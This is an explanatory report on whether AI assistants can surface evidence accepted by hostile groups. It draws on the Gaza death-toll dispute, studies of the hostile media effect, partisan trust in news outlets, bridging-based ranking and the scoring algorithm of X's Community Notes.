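# Whether AI assistants can find evidence that hostile factions both accept on contested facts

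## What it means for hostile groups to accept the same evidence

A contested fact is a question that has a true answer in principle but on which opposing groups hold different beliefs, such as how many people died in a war or whether a vaccine causes a disease. People now put such questions to AI assistants, which are chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. An assistant might find sources and wording that both groups accept, or it might only sound neutral while its choice of sources favours one of them. Telling these cases apart depends on what exactly the groups accept, and there is more than one possibility.

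Gaza's health ministry put the number of Palestinians killed in the Gaza war above 74,000 in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Palestinian death toll in Gaza war rises above 74,000* (2026). For most of the war, Israel rejected the ministry's figures, disputing both the source and the number itself. Israel argued that nobody could trust a ministry run by Hamas, while the United Nations accepted the same records as accurate, as Reuters (2026) reported. The Israeli military also insisted that Hamas inflated the count as propaganda, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* (2026).

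Source and statement can come apart. In January 2026 Israeli media reported that senior officers now accepted a toll of about 70,000, which did not require them to trust Hamas about anything else. (How far the military as an institution accepts the number is unclear. Camino Gonzalez (2026), in *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll*, quotes its spokesman's reply that the figures "do not reflect official IDF data".)

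Hostile groups may also disagree about how a fact is worded. Israeli officials and some Western outlets called Gaza's health ministry "Hamas-run", as The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026) describes. The label is accurate about who governed Gaza when the war began, but it also encourages readers to doubt the ministry's figures. This is an example of framing, which is the choice of words, context and emphasis used to present a fact. Leaving a word out is also framing. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) wrote up a dialogue among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders and avoided the term "occupation" to keep the language politically neutral. They acknowledged that the term has a recognised legal meaning and is central to the experience of many participants. A Palestinian reader could reasonably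 see the omission as taking a side.

People who agree on source, number and wording may still disagree about relevance. The ministry's toll does not separate civilians from militants, and it omits people still under the rubble and those who died of hunger or illness. An Israeli officer and a critic of Israel can both accept the figure of 70,000, but the officer may reply that what matters is how many of the dead were fighters, and the critic that what matters is the deaths the count omits.

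Cross-group acceptance means that members of each opposing group approve of the same source, statement or wording, whether or not it is true. An assistant could get both groups to accept the number but not the label.

### Acceptance, truth and belief

The war's death toll is a question of fact, though a hard one. Whether the war was just and how many civilian deaths a military aim can excuse are questions of values, which no count can settle. Many arguments mix the two. For example, people who care about whether murderers deserve to die, a question of values, tend to argue about whether the death penalty deters murder, a question of fact. Even a count of civilian deaths depends on how "civilian" is defined, so two people can agree on what a dead man did for a living and still disagree about whether he was a civilian.

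There is now evidence on the death toll that does not come from Gaza's health ministry. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,000 households in Gaza around the turn of 2025 and estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025 (95% confidence interval 63,600 to 86,800). The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090, or 34.7% lower. Critics have variously called the ministry's figures too high and too low, but *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* cites several recent studies that found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

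With that in hand, it is possible to fill in all four combinations of acceptance and truth:

- **Both sides accept it, and it is true.** A US-brokered ceasefire took effect in Gaza in October 2025.
- **Both sides accept it, and it is false.** In early 2003 most Americans in both parties believed that Iraq held stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no such stockpiles.
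- **One side rejects it, and it is true.** At least 49,090 people had died violently in Gaza by 5 January 2025. This was the ministry's count, and Israel disputed it at the time.
- **One side rejects it, and it is false.** The ministry systematically inflated its count. Israel's military maintained this and Palestinian officials did not.

Hostile groups can agree on a false claim, and an assistant that looks for agreement could mistake that for success. For example, if Israelis and Palestinians both accepted 70,000 as the full death toll in Gaza, they would probably be agreeing on a figure that is too low.

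Changing a belief is different from approving of a statement. People can agree that a sentence is fairly put without changing what they believe, or quietly change their minds while denouncing the source. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment that bears on this indirectly. A browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts in the social media feeds of 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election, using five alternative ranking methods. One method replaced political posts with posts that an LLM predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Taken together, the five methods narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, but had no detectable effect on news knowledge. This is limited evidence, because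 an LLM predicted which posts people would value, and people did not vote on them. General news knowledge is also not the same as belief about a contested fact. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that posts with appeal across parties also teach people anything.

### Why people reject evidence

Distrust of the source is the easiest reason to understand. Someone who thinks the ministry lies is sensible to discount its count, and ten more articles repeating that count should not change their mind. An independent survey might, but only if they believe it is independent. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research did the fieldwork for the household survey, and its head, Khalil Shikaki, has polled in the West Bank and Gaza for decades, according to Cyprus Mail's *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported* (2026). A reader who distrusts Palestinian institutions,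 or doubts that families in Gaza answer freely, can reject the survey's number too.

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In the classic demonstration, a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other suggesting that it doesn't. Each group uncritically accepted the study that supported its view and found faults in the other, and the two groups disagreed more afterward than before.

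Partisans find support for their views in mixed evidence, yet they complain that balanced news coverage is against them. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) studied this apparent exception in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*. They showed 144 Stanford students the same six segments of American network news, 36 minutes in all, about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut. Lebanese Christian militiamen had carried out the killings after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, and much of the coverage concerned Israel's responsibility. The students watched mostly in small mixed groups and then filled in a questionnaire.

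| | Pro-Israeli (68 students) | Neutral or mixed (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that seemed favourable / unfavourable | 16% / 57% | 19% / 54% | 42% / 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Both partisan groups thought the programmes favoured the other side. This is the hostile media effect, and scores of later experiments and surveys have extended it to other subjects.

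The groups seem to have disagreed about the programmes' fairness for two reasons. They reported different content, as the middle row shows, and they judged the same content by different standards. When the researchers statistically held constant what each student thought the programmes contained, the two groups still disagreed about whether the programmes were fair. Someone who believes the truth lies almost entirely on one side will think an even-handed report is distorted, and will be right if that belief is correct.

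Knowledge did not help. Within both partisan groups, students who rated themselves as better informed saw more bias against their side. (The researchers also tried an objective 16-item quiz but largely set it aside, because disputes over the facts made the answers hard to score. Anyone who plans to grade an AI assistant on contested facts will run into the same trouble.)

The study's pro-Arab group was small, its subjects were students, and it had no independent measure of how fair the coverage was. The effect also doesn't always appear. In earlier pilot studies, Carter and Reagan supporters rated articles about the 1980 election after it was over, when few of them still cared, and showed no general tendency to see hostile bias. The effect requires an issue people care about, and those are the issues on which an assistant would most need both sides to accept its answer. The effect also means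 that complaints from both sides are poor evidence of balance, because fair coverage produces them and so can coverage that systematically favors one side in its wording, its choice of sources or what it leaves out.

### Which news sources both parties trust

An assistant could try to get around distrust by citing only outlets that both sides already trust, but in the United States few qualify. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll that asked 2,102 adult citizens about 48 news outlets. More Democrats trusted than distrusted 42 of them, and more Republicans trusted than distrusted 15. Only 10 outlets were on both lists, including The Weather Channel, Forbes, the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, Business Insider and the Economist. CNN and Fox News were the most divisive. Net trust (the share who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy)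 differed between the parties by 85 points for each, in opposite directions.

An older survey with a different list of outlets shows even less overlap. *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 9,482 adults about 30 outlets in March 2025. CNN was trusted by 58% of Democrats and distrusted by 58% of Republicans, while Fox News was trusted by 56% of Republicans and distrusted by 64% of Democrats. Only Forbes and the Wall Street Journal were more trusted than distrusted in each party, according to KPRC's *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources* (2025).

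Trust in the news media as a whole has edged up. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes a small rise from last year's record low mainly to Republicans, and *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) reports gains in both parties. Average trust in individual outlets fell slightly in YouGov's poll, but the polls asked different questions in different months, so they do not necessarily conflict. The gap between the parties remains wide, with 50% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans trusting the mass media, according to the Gallup figures in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026).

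An AI assistant that cited only sources both parties trust would therefore rely heavily on the business press and weather outlets. Those might be enough for questions about inflation or a hurricane. For questions about deaths in Gaza or the conduct of an election, the assistant would have to leave out much of the relevant reporting, and the outlets it could still cite would not be more accurate on those subjects just because both parties trust them.

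### Ranking by agreement across groups

Another approach is to ask people about particular statements and ignore the outlet's reputation. Social media platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, comments and time spent, which rewards divisive material. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) proposed rewarding material that bridges divides instead. In its most common form, this method ranks items by how much shared approval they get from people who usually disagree with each other.

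The simplest version is max-min agreement. Each statement gets as its score the approval it receives in the group that likes it least, and the statement with the highest score wins. Konya and colleagues write it as

$$a_{\min}(s, \mathcal{G}) = \min\{a(s, G) \mid G \in \mathcal{G}\}$$

where $a(s, G)$ is the share of group $G$ that agrees with statement $s$, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups.

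Suppose that group one makes up 80% of voters and group two 20%, and that they vote on two statements.

| | Group one (80%) | Group two (20%) | All voters | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 40% | 84% | 40% |
| Statement B | 72% | 70% | 71.6% | 70% |

The overall figure for A is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84, and for B it is 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 70 = 71.6. A ranks first by majority support, although most of group two rejects it, while B ranks first by max-min. Group sizes do not affect the max-min score, so B would still win if group two made up only 2% of voters. Under majority ranking, A wins whenever group one exceeds about 57% of voters.

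Protecting the smaller group in this way also lets it block true statements. If statement A were true, 60% of a group that makes up a fifth of the voters would have kept it from the top. Vague statements also have an advantage, so "many people have died in Gaza" would beat any specific number. Somebody also has to define the groups. Konya and colleagues point out that if one adds divisions by age, gender and religiosity, low predicted support in a single subgroup can rule out a statement that would have bridged the main divide. X's Community Notes, where users write and rate corrections to posts, infers the divide from how people rate. Clyde (2022) objects to the whole programme in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*.

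Proponents of bridging do not promise agreement on facts. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines the goal as mutual understanding and trust across divides, and explicitly not as "making everyone believe the same things". A high max-min score measures acceptance, so separate evidence is needed to establish whether the statement is true, such as the household survey supplied for Gaza.

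### What "without a stake" could mean

An AI assistant seems well suited to finding statements that both sides accept because it belongs to neither side. That is right in a narrow sense. An LLM has no vote and no relatives in Gaza or Israel, and it gains nothing whether the death toll is 50,000 or 75,000, so it lacks the obvious motive for lying that people suspect in a ministry or an army.

But other people and systems have already shaped what reaches the model. Its training data contain far more text in some languages, and from some countries' media, than others. Its developer, which has customers, investors and governments to consider, decides which answers training rewards and which instructions the model gets. When the assistant looks something up, a search tool picks a handful of pages out of thousands. Ovadya and Thorburn count search engines and language models among the systems that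 make many of the choices before a person chooses anything. A heading in Ovadya's earlier report on ranking, "System neutrality is a mirage", also applies to AI assistants.

"Without a stake" would be more useful if it meant that the assistant treats evidence of equal quality the same way whichever side it helps. Outsiders can test that, at least partly, by measuring slant in its answers. Even if the assistant met this standard, one or both sides might not see it as disinterested. Vallone and colleagues expected even the most impartial mediators to face accusations of bias.

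The sources an assistant finds can greatly affect its answer, even if it has no motive to favour either side. Suppose someone had asked an assistant at the end of January 2026 whether Israel accepted the Gaza death toll. The search tool might have returned a Washington Examiner article with a headline saying that Israel accepted the ministry's estimate, or one from The New Arab with a headline saying that Israel denied accepting it. Both articles gave the ministry's count as 71,667. An assistant that faithfully summarised the first result could have answered yes or no, depending on which article it was.

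## How X's Community Notes tests whether both sides accept a note

Community Notes, the largest crowdsourced fact-checking system, uses bridging-based ranking, which means X shows a user's correction to the public only if people who usually disagree have both found it helpful. Twitter, as X was then called, launched the system in January 2021 as an American pilot named Birdwatch. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes by about 1.07 million people.

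### From proposal to publication

If a post claims that a vaccine has killed thousands of people, a contributor can propose a note of up to 280 characters, with a link of any length counting as one character. New contributors start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once they have helped five notes reach a verdict, as Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) explain in *Community Notes*.

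Other contributors rate the proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons such as good sources or neutral language. At this stage the note's status is "Needs More Ratings" and the public can't see it. X recalculates all the scores about once an hour. If the note does well enough, its status changes to "Currently Rated Helpful", and after a hold of 30 to 60 minutes X shows it to everyone under the post. If it does badly enough, it becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Later ratings can reverse either result until the note is two weeks old, when its status usually locks.

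X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post they address went up, according to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

### How the model separates helpfulness from viewpoint

X tells users that a note appears if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. But contributors never state their politics, so X has to infer their points of view from how they rate. The method comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who described it in *Birdwatch* while working at Twitter. They adapted matrix factorisation, a standard technique for recommending films or products. Each rating becomes a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful), and the model predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$:

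$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater intercept. Someone who marks nearly everything helpful has a high one. (*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls it "Contributor Friendliness".)
- $i_n$ is the note intercept, the part of a note's ratings that neither the raters' generosity nor their viewpoints explain. X uses this number to decide on publication.
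- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note, which place both on one axis with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

X learns all of these numbers together, from the ratings alone. In Andreou and Sirivianos's reconstruction, the intercepts for raters and notes start at zero and the factors at small random values. The software compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this 300 times. Raters who judged the same notes alike end up close together on the axis, and raters who judged them in opposite ways end up far apart. Nothing in the data identifies anyone as a Republican or a Democrat. The axis is simply the line that best accounts for who disagrees with whom, and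 on X it turns out to be mainly left against right. (Andreou and Sirivianos also found a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions and which X's model leaves out.)

Community Notes looks for notes that both sides accept, so it leaves the product $f_u f_n$ out of a note's score and uses what remains. A film service would use the product to recommend films that suit each person's taste.

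This works only if partisan support goes into the product and stays out of the note intercept. The equation alone doesn't guarantee that, because a note popular with one side could get a high factor or a high intercept and the predictions might be equally good. Wojcik and colleagues settled the matter with a penalty. The software minimises

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

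where the sum runs over all ratings. A given amount of intercept costs five times as much as the same amount of factor, so the software uses factors wherever they can explain the ratings.

A simplified case shows the size of the effect. One camp of raters is fixed at +1 on the axis and the other at −1. A note receives a great many ratings, each 0.5 higher or lower than the rater's usual habits would predict.

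| Who approves of the note | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Both camps | 0 | 0.50 |
| The +1 camp, while the −1 camp does not rate it | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| The +1 camp, while the −1 camp disapproves | 0.50 | 0 |

When both camps approve, a factor is useless, because anything that raised the prediction for one camp would lower it for the other. The intercept has to explain everything. When only one camp has rated the note, the intercept and the factor must add up to 0.5, and the penalty is smallest when the factor is five times the intercept. Unanimous praise from one side therefore earns almost nothing, even though nobody has objected. (Raters with milder views count for more. With the approving camp at +0.5, the intercept would be 0.22.)

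### The publication thresholds

To rate a note "helpful", X's main scorer requires an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. The limit on the factor excludes notes that score well overall but lean heavily to one side. In the 2022 version, an intercept of −0.08 or lower made a note "not helpful", and anything in between needed more ratings.

The deployed system also requires helpful ratings to outnumber unhelpful ones by some minimum, and it can block a note because of the reasons that raters tick. X runs separate models for countries that joined recently, for certain topics and for language communities. Since November 2025, another model, the Gaussian scorer, has been able to publish notes that have fewer ratings. When Laprevotte rebuilt the main scorer, only 59.2% of the notes that X had published met both of its main conditions. Some of the rest were presumably published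 by another route, but the rebuilt scorer also reproduced the original only moderately well.

X also filters the raters. In the 2022 version, a person's ratings counted only if at least 66% of their early ratings matched the notes' provisional verdicts. This rule and a similar one for people who wrote poor notes removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. The rules were meant to keep out careless and malicious raters, which seems reasonable, but they could also reduce the influence of a group that sincerely and regularly disagrees with the verdicts, whose acceptance of a note would be informative.

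### Why a well-liked note can stay hidden

The penalty on intercepts also holds back notes that have few ratings. Laprevotte shows that the note intercept is approximately

$$i_n = r \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

where $k$ is the number of ratings and $r$ is the mean rating left over once the overall mean, the rater intercepts and the viewpoint products have been subtracted. Each note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero, which real ratings must outweigh. (The 8.97 is 0.15 times the average number of ratings per note, which is about 60.)

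To reach an intercept of 0.40, a note needs at least $3.588/(r - 0.40)$ ratings:

| Mean leftover rating $r$ | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or lower | never enough |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.80 | 9 |

So a small drop in enthusiasm can double the number of ratings a note needs, and a lukewarm supporter can disqualify a note. A note with 36 ratings and an $r$ of 0.50 has an intercept of 0.4003, just enough to qualify. If one more person likes it but has a leftover rating of only 0.3, the intercept falls to 0.398 and the note no longer qualifies.

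The size of this volume effect depends on how X's code scales the penalty, which researchers describe differently. Andreou and Sirivianos treat the penalty as a fixed amount per note, which would make the effect far weaker.

If Laprevotte's formula is right, the label "Needs More Ratings" is often literally true. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every condition of the main scorer except the intercept. About a third of them had an $r$ above 0.40 and would have qualified if enough similar ratings had arrived. Of the notes in that third that were at least 180 days old, however, 69% received no ratings from eligible raters after the first three days.

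Laprevotte tested whether the held-back notes are less acceptable to people by replaying X's data with a different rule. Under this rule, X would publish a note if, among other conditions, support in each camp were at least as strong, and opposition at least as weak, as for five notes that X published earlier. The rule would have added 35,945 notes to those X published between November 2025 and August 2026.

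Laprevotte compared them using ratings from people X had shown notes to at random, who are less likely to have come to a note because they cared about the post. Of their ratings of either "helpful" or "unhelpful", 85.8% were "helpful" for the added notes and 86.5% for the notes that only X's system published. The volume requirement therefore seems to hide many notes that people would accept about as readily. But it also makes coordinated manipulation harder. Five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published under the new rule, compared with 4.0% under X's.

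### Whether the wider public accepts the notes

People who volunteer to rate notes may not be typical of their side, so their agreement doesn't show that ordinary Democrats and Republicans agree. Wojcik and colleagues tested this by surveying Twitter users who were not contributors. In April 2022 they showed 15,935 people potentially misleading tweets from a set with 46 notes. Some saw only the tweet, others saw the tweet and its note, and a third group judged whether the note was helpful.

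Both parties accepted the notes that the algorithm selected, but Democrats did so more than Republicans. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes somewhat or extremely helpful, so their max-min score is a little under 50%. Many of the other Republicans were neutral, and at least 70% of each party either found the notes helpful or were neutral.

The bridging step helped. An earlier version of Birdwatch had selected any note that at least 84% of its raters called helpful, regardless of who the raters were. In a December 2021 survey, Democrats found notes from the bridging algorithm about three percentage points more helpful than notes from simpler methods, while Republicans, who liked the notes less, found them about ten points more helpful.

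When surveyed in April 2022, people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim than people who saw the tweet alone, with no significant difference between the parties. Yet the notes had no clear effect on whether people called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that many people concede a specific claim is wrong but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth. Partisans might respond the same way to an AI assistant that corrected their facts.

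These results are encouraging, but they come from Twitter's own staff and a small set of notes. People also answered right after reading, so the change may not have lasted. Later work on belief supports these results. *Trust the crowd* concludes that crowdsourced fact-checks reduce confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert fact-checks.

### What kind of evidence wins approval

Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, analysed 41,128 notes and 2.8 million ratings from October 2022 to June 2023. Nearly 89% of the notes linked to an outside source. The odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times as high for notes with a link, by far the largest effect they found. If half of raters rated a note without a link helpful, about 70% would rate a similar note with a link helpful.

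About half of all links led to news outlets and 18% to public authorities such as government websites. The most cited domains were Twitter itself, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and the fact-checking site Snopes. Sources differed in how much they helped:

| Type of source | Share of links | Change in odds of a helpful rating |
|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-checkers | 3% | +30% |
| Public authorities | 18% | +19% |
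| Social media posts | 14% | +19% |
| News outlets | 50% | +9% |
| Scientific literature | 7% | +3% |
| Encyclopedias | 6% | no significant change |

Surprisingly, linking to a social media post helps a note more than linking to a scientific paper. One possible reason is that a link to a post often leads directly to what somebody said, which a reader can check in seconds, whereas few people can check a paper. If so, raters reward evidence they can verify themselves, which would be useful for an assistant to know.

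Solovev and Pröllochs also looked at the political bias of linked sources, using scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered about half of the links. Notes that linked to highly biased sources were about 10% less likely to be found helpful than notes that linked to sources with little bias. This held for both left-leaning and right-leaning sources, though the difference was somewhat larger for left-leaning ones. On posts about politics, the difference disappeared.

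None of this directly measures cross-group acceptance. Solovev and Pröllochs counted all helpful votes together and didn't use the note intercept, so some of the effects could come mainly from one camp. The study was also observational, and people who add a link may write better notes in other ways. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between writers, but it couldn't control for how much care a writer took over a particular note.

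Publication is a stricter test, because it requires the approval of both camps. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking foundation, which found that 8.3% of all proposed notes were published, compared with 12% of those citing a professional fact-checker. This is some evidence that citing a professional fact-checker helps a note win approval from both camps, even though many people, especially Republicans, say that fact-checkers are biased. Perhaps raters who distrust fact-checkers as a group still accept a particular fact-check when they can read its evidence.

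### Whether accepted notes are true

The model does not check whether a note is true, so published notes will be reliably accurate only if raters on both sides tend to approve of accurate notes.

The most cited evidence is a 2024 medical review in JAMA. Its researchers found 657 notes about COVID-19 vaccines among 45,783 notes from the year to December 2023. They examined a random sample of 205, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before resolving their differences. They judged 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 49% of notes cited highly credible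 sources such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets, and 7% cited sources such as blogs and tabloids.

That is an impressive record on a subject that divides Americans, but the notes may not have been hard to get right. More than a third concerned conspiracy theories, and one of the review's authors said that notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation".

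Comparisons with professional fact-checkers also favour the notes. Laprevotte cites a 2022 study by Mohammed Saeed and colleagues, who found that Birdwatch notes and fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. In experiments, small politically balanced crowds have also matched professionals. Some notes are not independent of the fact-checkers, though, because they link to Snopes or a similar site and repeat its conclusion. A comparison can also include only the claims that both groups chose to check.

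X's notes tend to appear on the posts that need them. *Fact-check?* (2026) compared posts on ten named topics and found that inaccurate posts received displayed notes more often than accurate posts on every topic. However, DW's *Fact check* reports that two researchers at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, found that only 67% of the notes rated helpful from Election Day in 2024 were on posts that contained something to fact-check. It is hard to say what accuracy would mean for the other 33%.

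The larger problem with all such figures is selection. The medical review seems to have covered only notes that X published. The Washington Times (2024) describes the notes as "appended" to posts, and Stewart and colleagues cite the review as evidence about notes rated helpful. Very different systems could produce a high rate of accuracy among published notes.

Suppose contributors propose 1,000 notes, 800 of them accurate, and X publishes 90, of which 88 are accurate. Then 98% of published notes are accurate, compared with 80% of proposed notes, so the ratings have improved accuracy. But 712 accurate notes, 89% of all the accurate ones, remain unpublished. Now suppose instead that 980 of the 1,000 proposed notes were accurate. X could pick 90 at random and still expect 98% to be accurate, so the bridging algorithm would have added nothing to accuracy. To tell these cases apart, someone would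 have to check a random sample of the unpublished notes by the same standard.

Many accurate notes appear to go unpublished. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about American elections and found that X had failed to display an accurate note on 209 of them (Fortune, 2024).

Requiring approval from both sides also changes which subjects the published notes cover, and these are probably easier cases than the notes that fail. A 98% accuracy rate for published vaccine notes therefore can't be applied to a note about who is to blame for a particular air strike, even if one were published. The algorithm also doesn't protect against errors that both sides share. If Community Notes had existed in early 2003, raters from both parties would probably have marked a correct note about Iraq's weapons unhelpful.

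## Where cross-party agreement fails: elections, Gaza and vaccines

In June 2026 a false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, the leading conservative in the Los Angeles mayoral election, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update to the count. He had won more than a quarter of the votes until then, so a true zero would have been strong evidence of fraud. Dozens of notes correcting the rumour never reached the public.

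The county never reported such an update. *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes* (McCullough, 2026) traced the rumour to the Associated Press (AP), which supplies vote totals to news websites. On election night the AP's automated feed collected new votes for one group of candidates and, exactly one minute later, for another group that included Pratt. Screenshots taken during that minute show his total unchanged.

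| | First results | Screenshot | Complete update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen Bass | 117,579 | 130,429 | 130,429 |
| Spencer Pratt | 86,323 | 86,323 | 108,193 |
| Nithya Raman | 61,949 | 71,470 | 71,470 |

Pratt gained 21,870 votes in the update, more than either rival. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, reviewed the county's records and called the claim false. A conservative who distrusted both the county and the AP could have relied on an official from their own side.

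In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) counted 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together, the posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one notes debunked the claim and eight defended it. X had published none of the 60 by 10 June, when DiResta downloaded the data. In October, DiResta wrote in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that none had cleared the rating process.

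DiResta concludes that when one political faction is motivated to believe a rumour, its members can in effect veto a basic fact-check. This probably happened here, but the case doesn't prove it. DiResta does not report how each camp's raters voted, and raters can mark a note unhelpful for other reasons, such as its sources or tone. It is also a single case, and it attracted attention because the notes failed.

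### Missing, under-rated and deadlocked notes

A false post can stay uncorrected because nobody proposes a note, too few people rate the notes, or the raters disagree. More writers would help in the first case and more raters in the second, but neither would do much when raters disagree.

X gives the same status, "Needs More Ratings", to notes with too few ratings and notes on which raters are deadlocked. To tell them apart, DiResta used NoteTracker, a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University. Nearly all the notes about Pratt had plenty of ratings but were classed as "No Consensus".

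Headline figures about uncorrected posts usually combine all three problems. In October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, reported that X had failed to flag 93.1% of the false midterm election claims NewsGuard had identified, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts carried a note. That is a poor result for readers, but the figures don't distinguish between missing, ignored and disputed notes.

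*The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, comes closer to an answer with two smaller samples. The first was 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. X displayed a note on 10% of them. About half of the others had a proposed note that had not won enough helpful ratings, and the rest had no proposed note. The second sample was 50 posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. X displayed a note on just over 20% of these. Fewer than 15% of the others had a proposed note that failed, so posts in this sample lacked notes mainly because nobody had written one.

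Notes in Greek are an example of under-rating. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, while the median for all notes was 37. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek rate to 11.7%. Recruiting more Greek-speaking raters would probably close the gap.

American election notes are published at close to the unadjusted Greek rate, but political notes get plenty of attention. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes written up to March 2025. Political posts made up 65% of posts with proposed notes and drew 77% of the ratings.

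De la Fuente and colleagues also reviewed the 25 notes about the 2024 American elections that had the most ratings. They judged 11 of these to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two of the 11. The other nine were unlikely to be published even with more ratings. The sample is tiny, and the institute's own analysts judged the notes. They also found that 14 of the 25 did not meet these criteria, so the raters were not just blocking good notes.

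### Publication rates by topic

Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into ten topics by keyword. For each topic, they report how often X published the notes and how strongly the notes divided raters along the main, roughly left/right axis.

| Topic | Notes | Published | Average distance from the centre of the left/right axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,183 | 22.2% | 0.25 |
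| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11,640 | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 12,247 | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% | 0.40 |

X publishes notes about scams roughly four times as often as notes about elections or Gaza. That makes sense, since people of every political view dislike being cheated. The rate for Gaza is low but it still amounts to about 6,300 published notes, so agreement on particular facts about the war is possible. (The categories are rough. Only 21% of notes matched any keyword, the keywords were mostly English, and a note about Ukraine that mentioned a president counted as an election note.)

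X published a smaller share of election notes than of all notes in the United States and in three European countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that around the 2024 US presidential election, X published 6.9% of election notes but 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. The gap was smaller in Britain (8.2% against 10.9%), France (12.8% against 16.8%) and Germany (8.6% against 11.9%).

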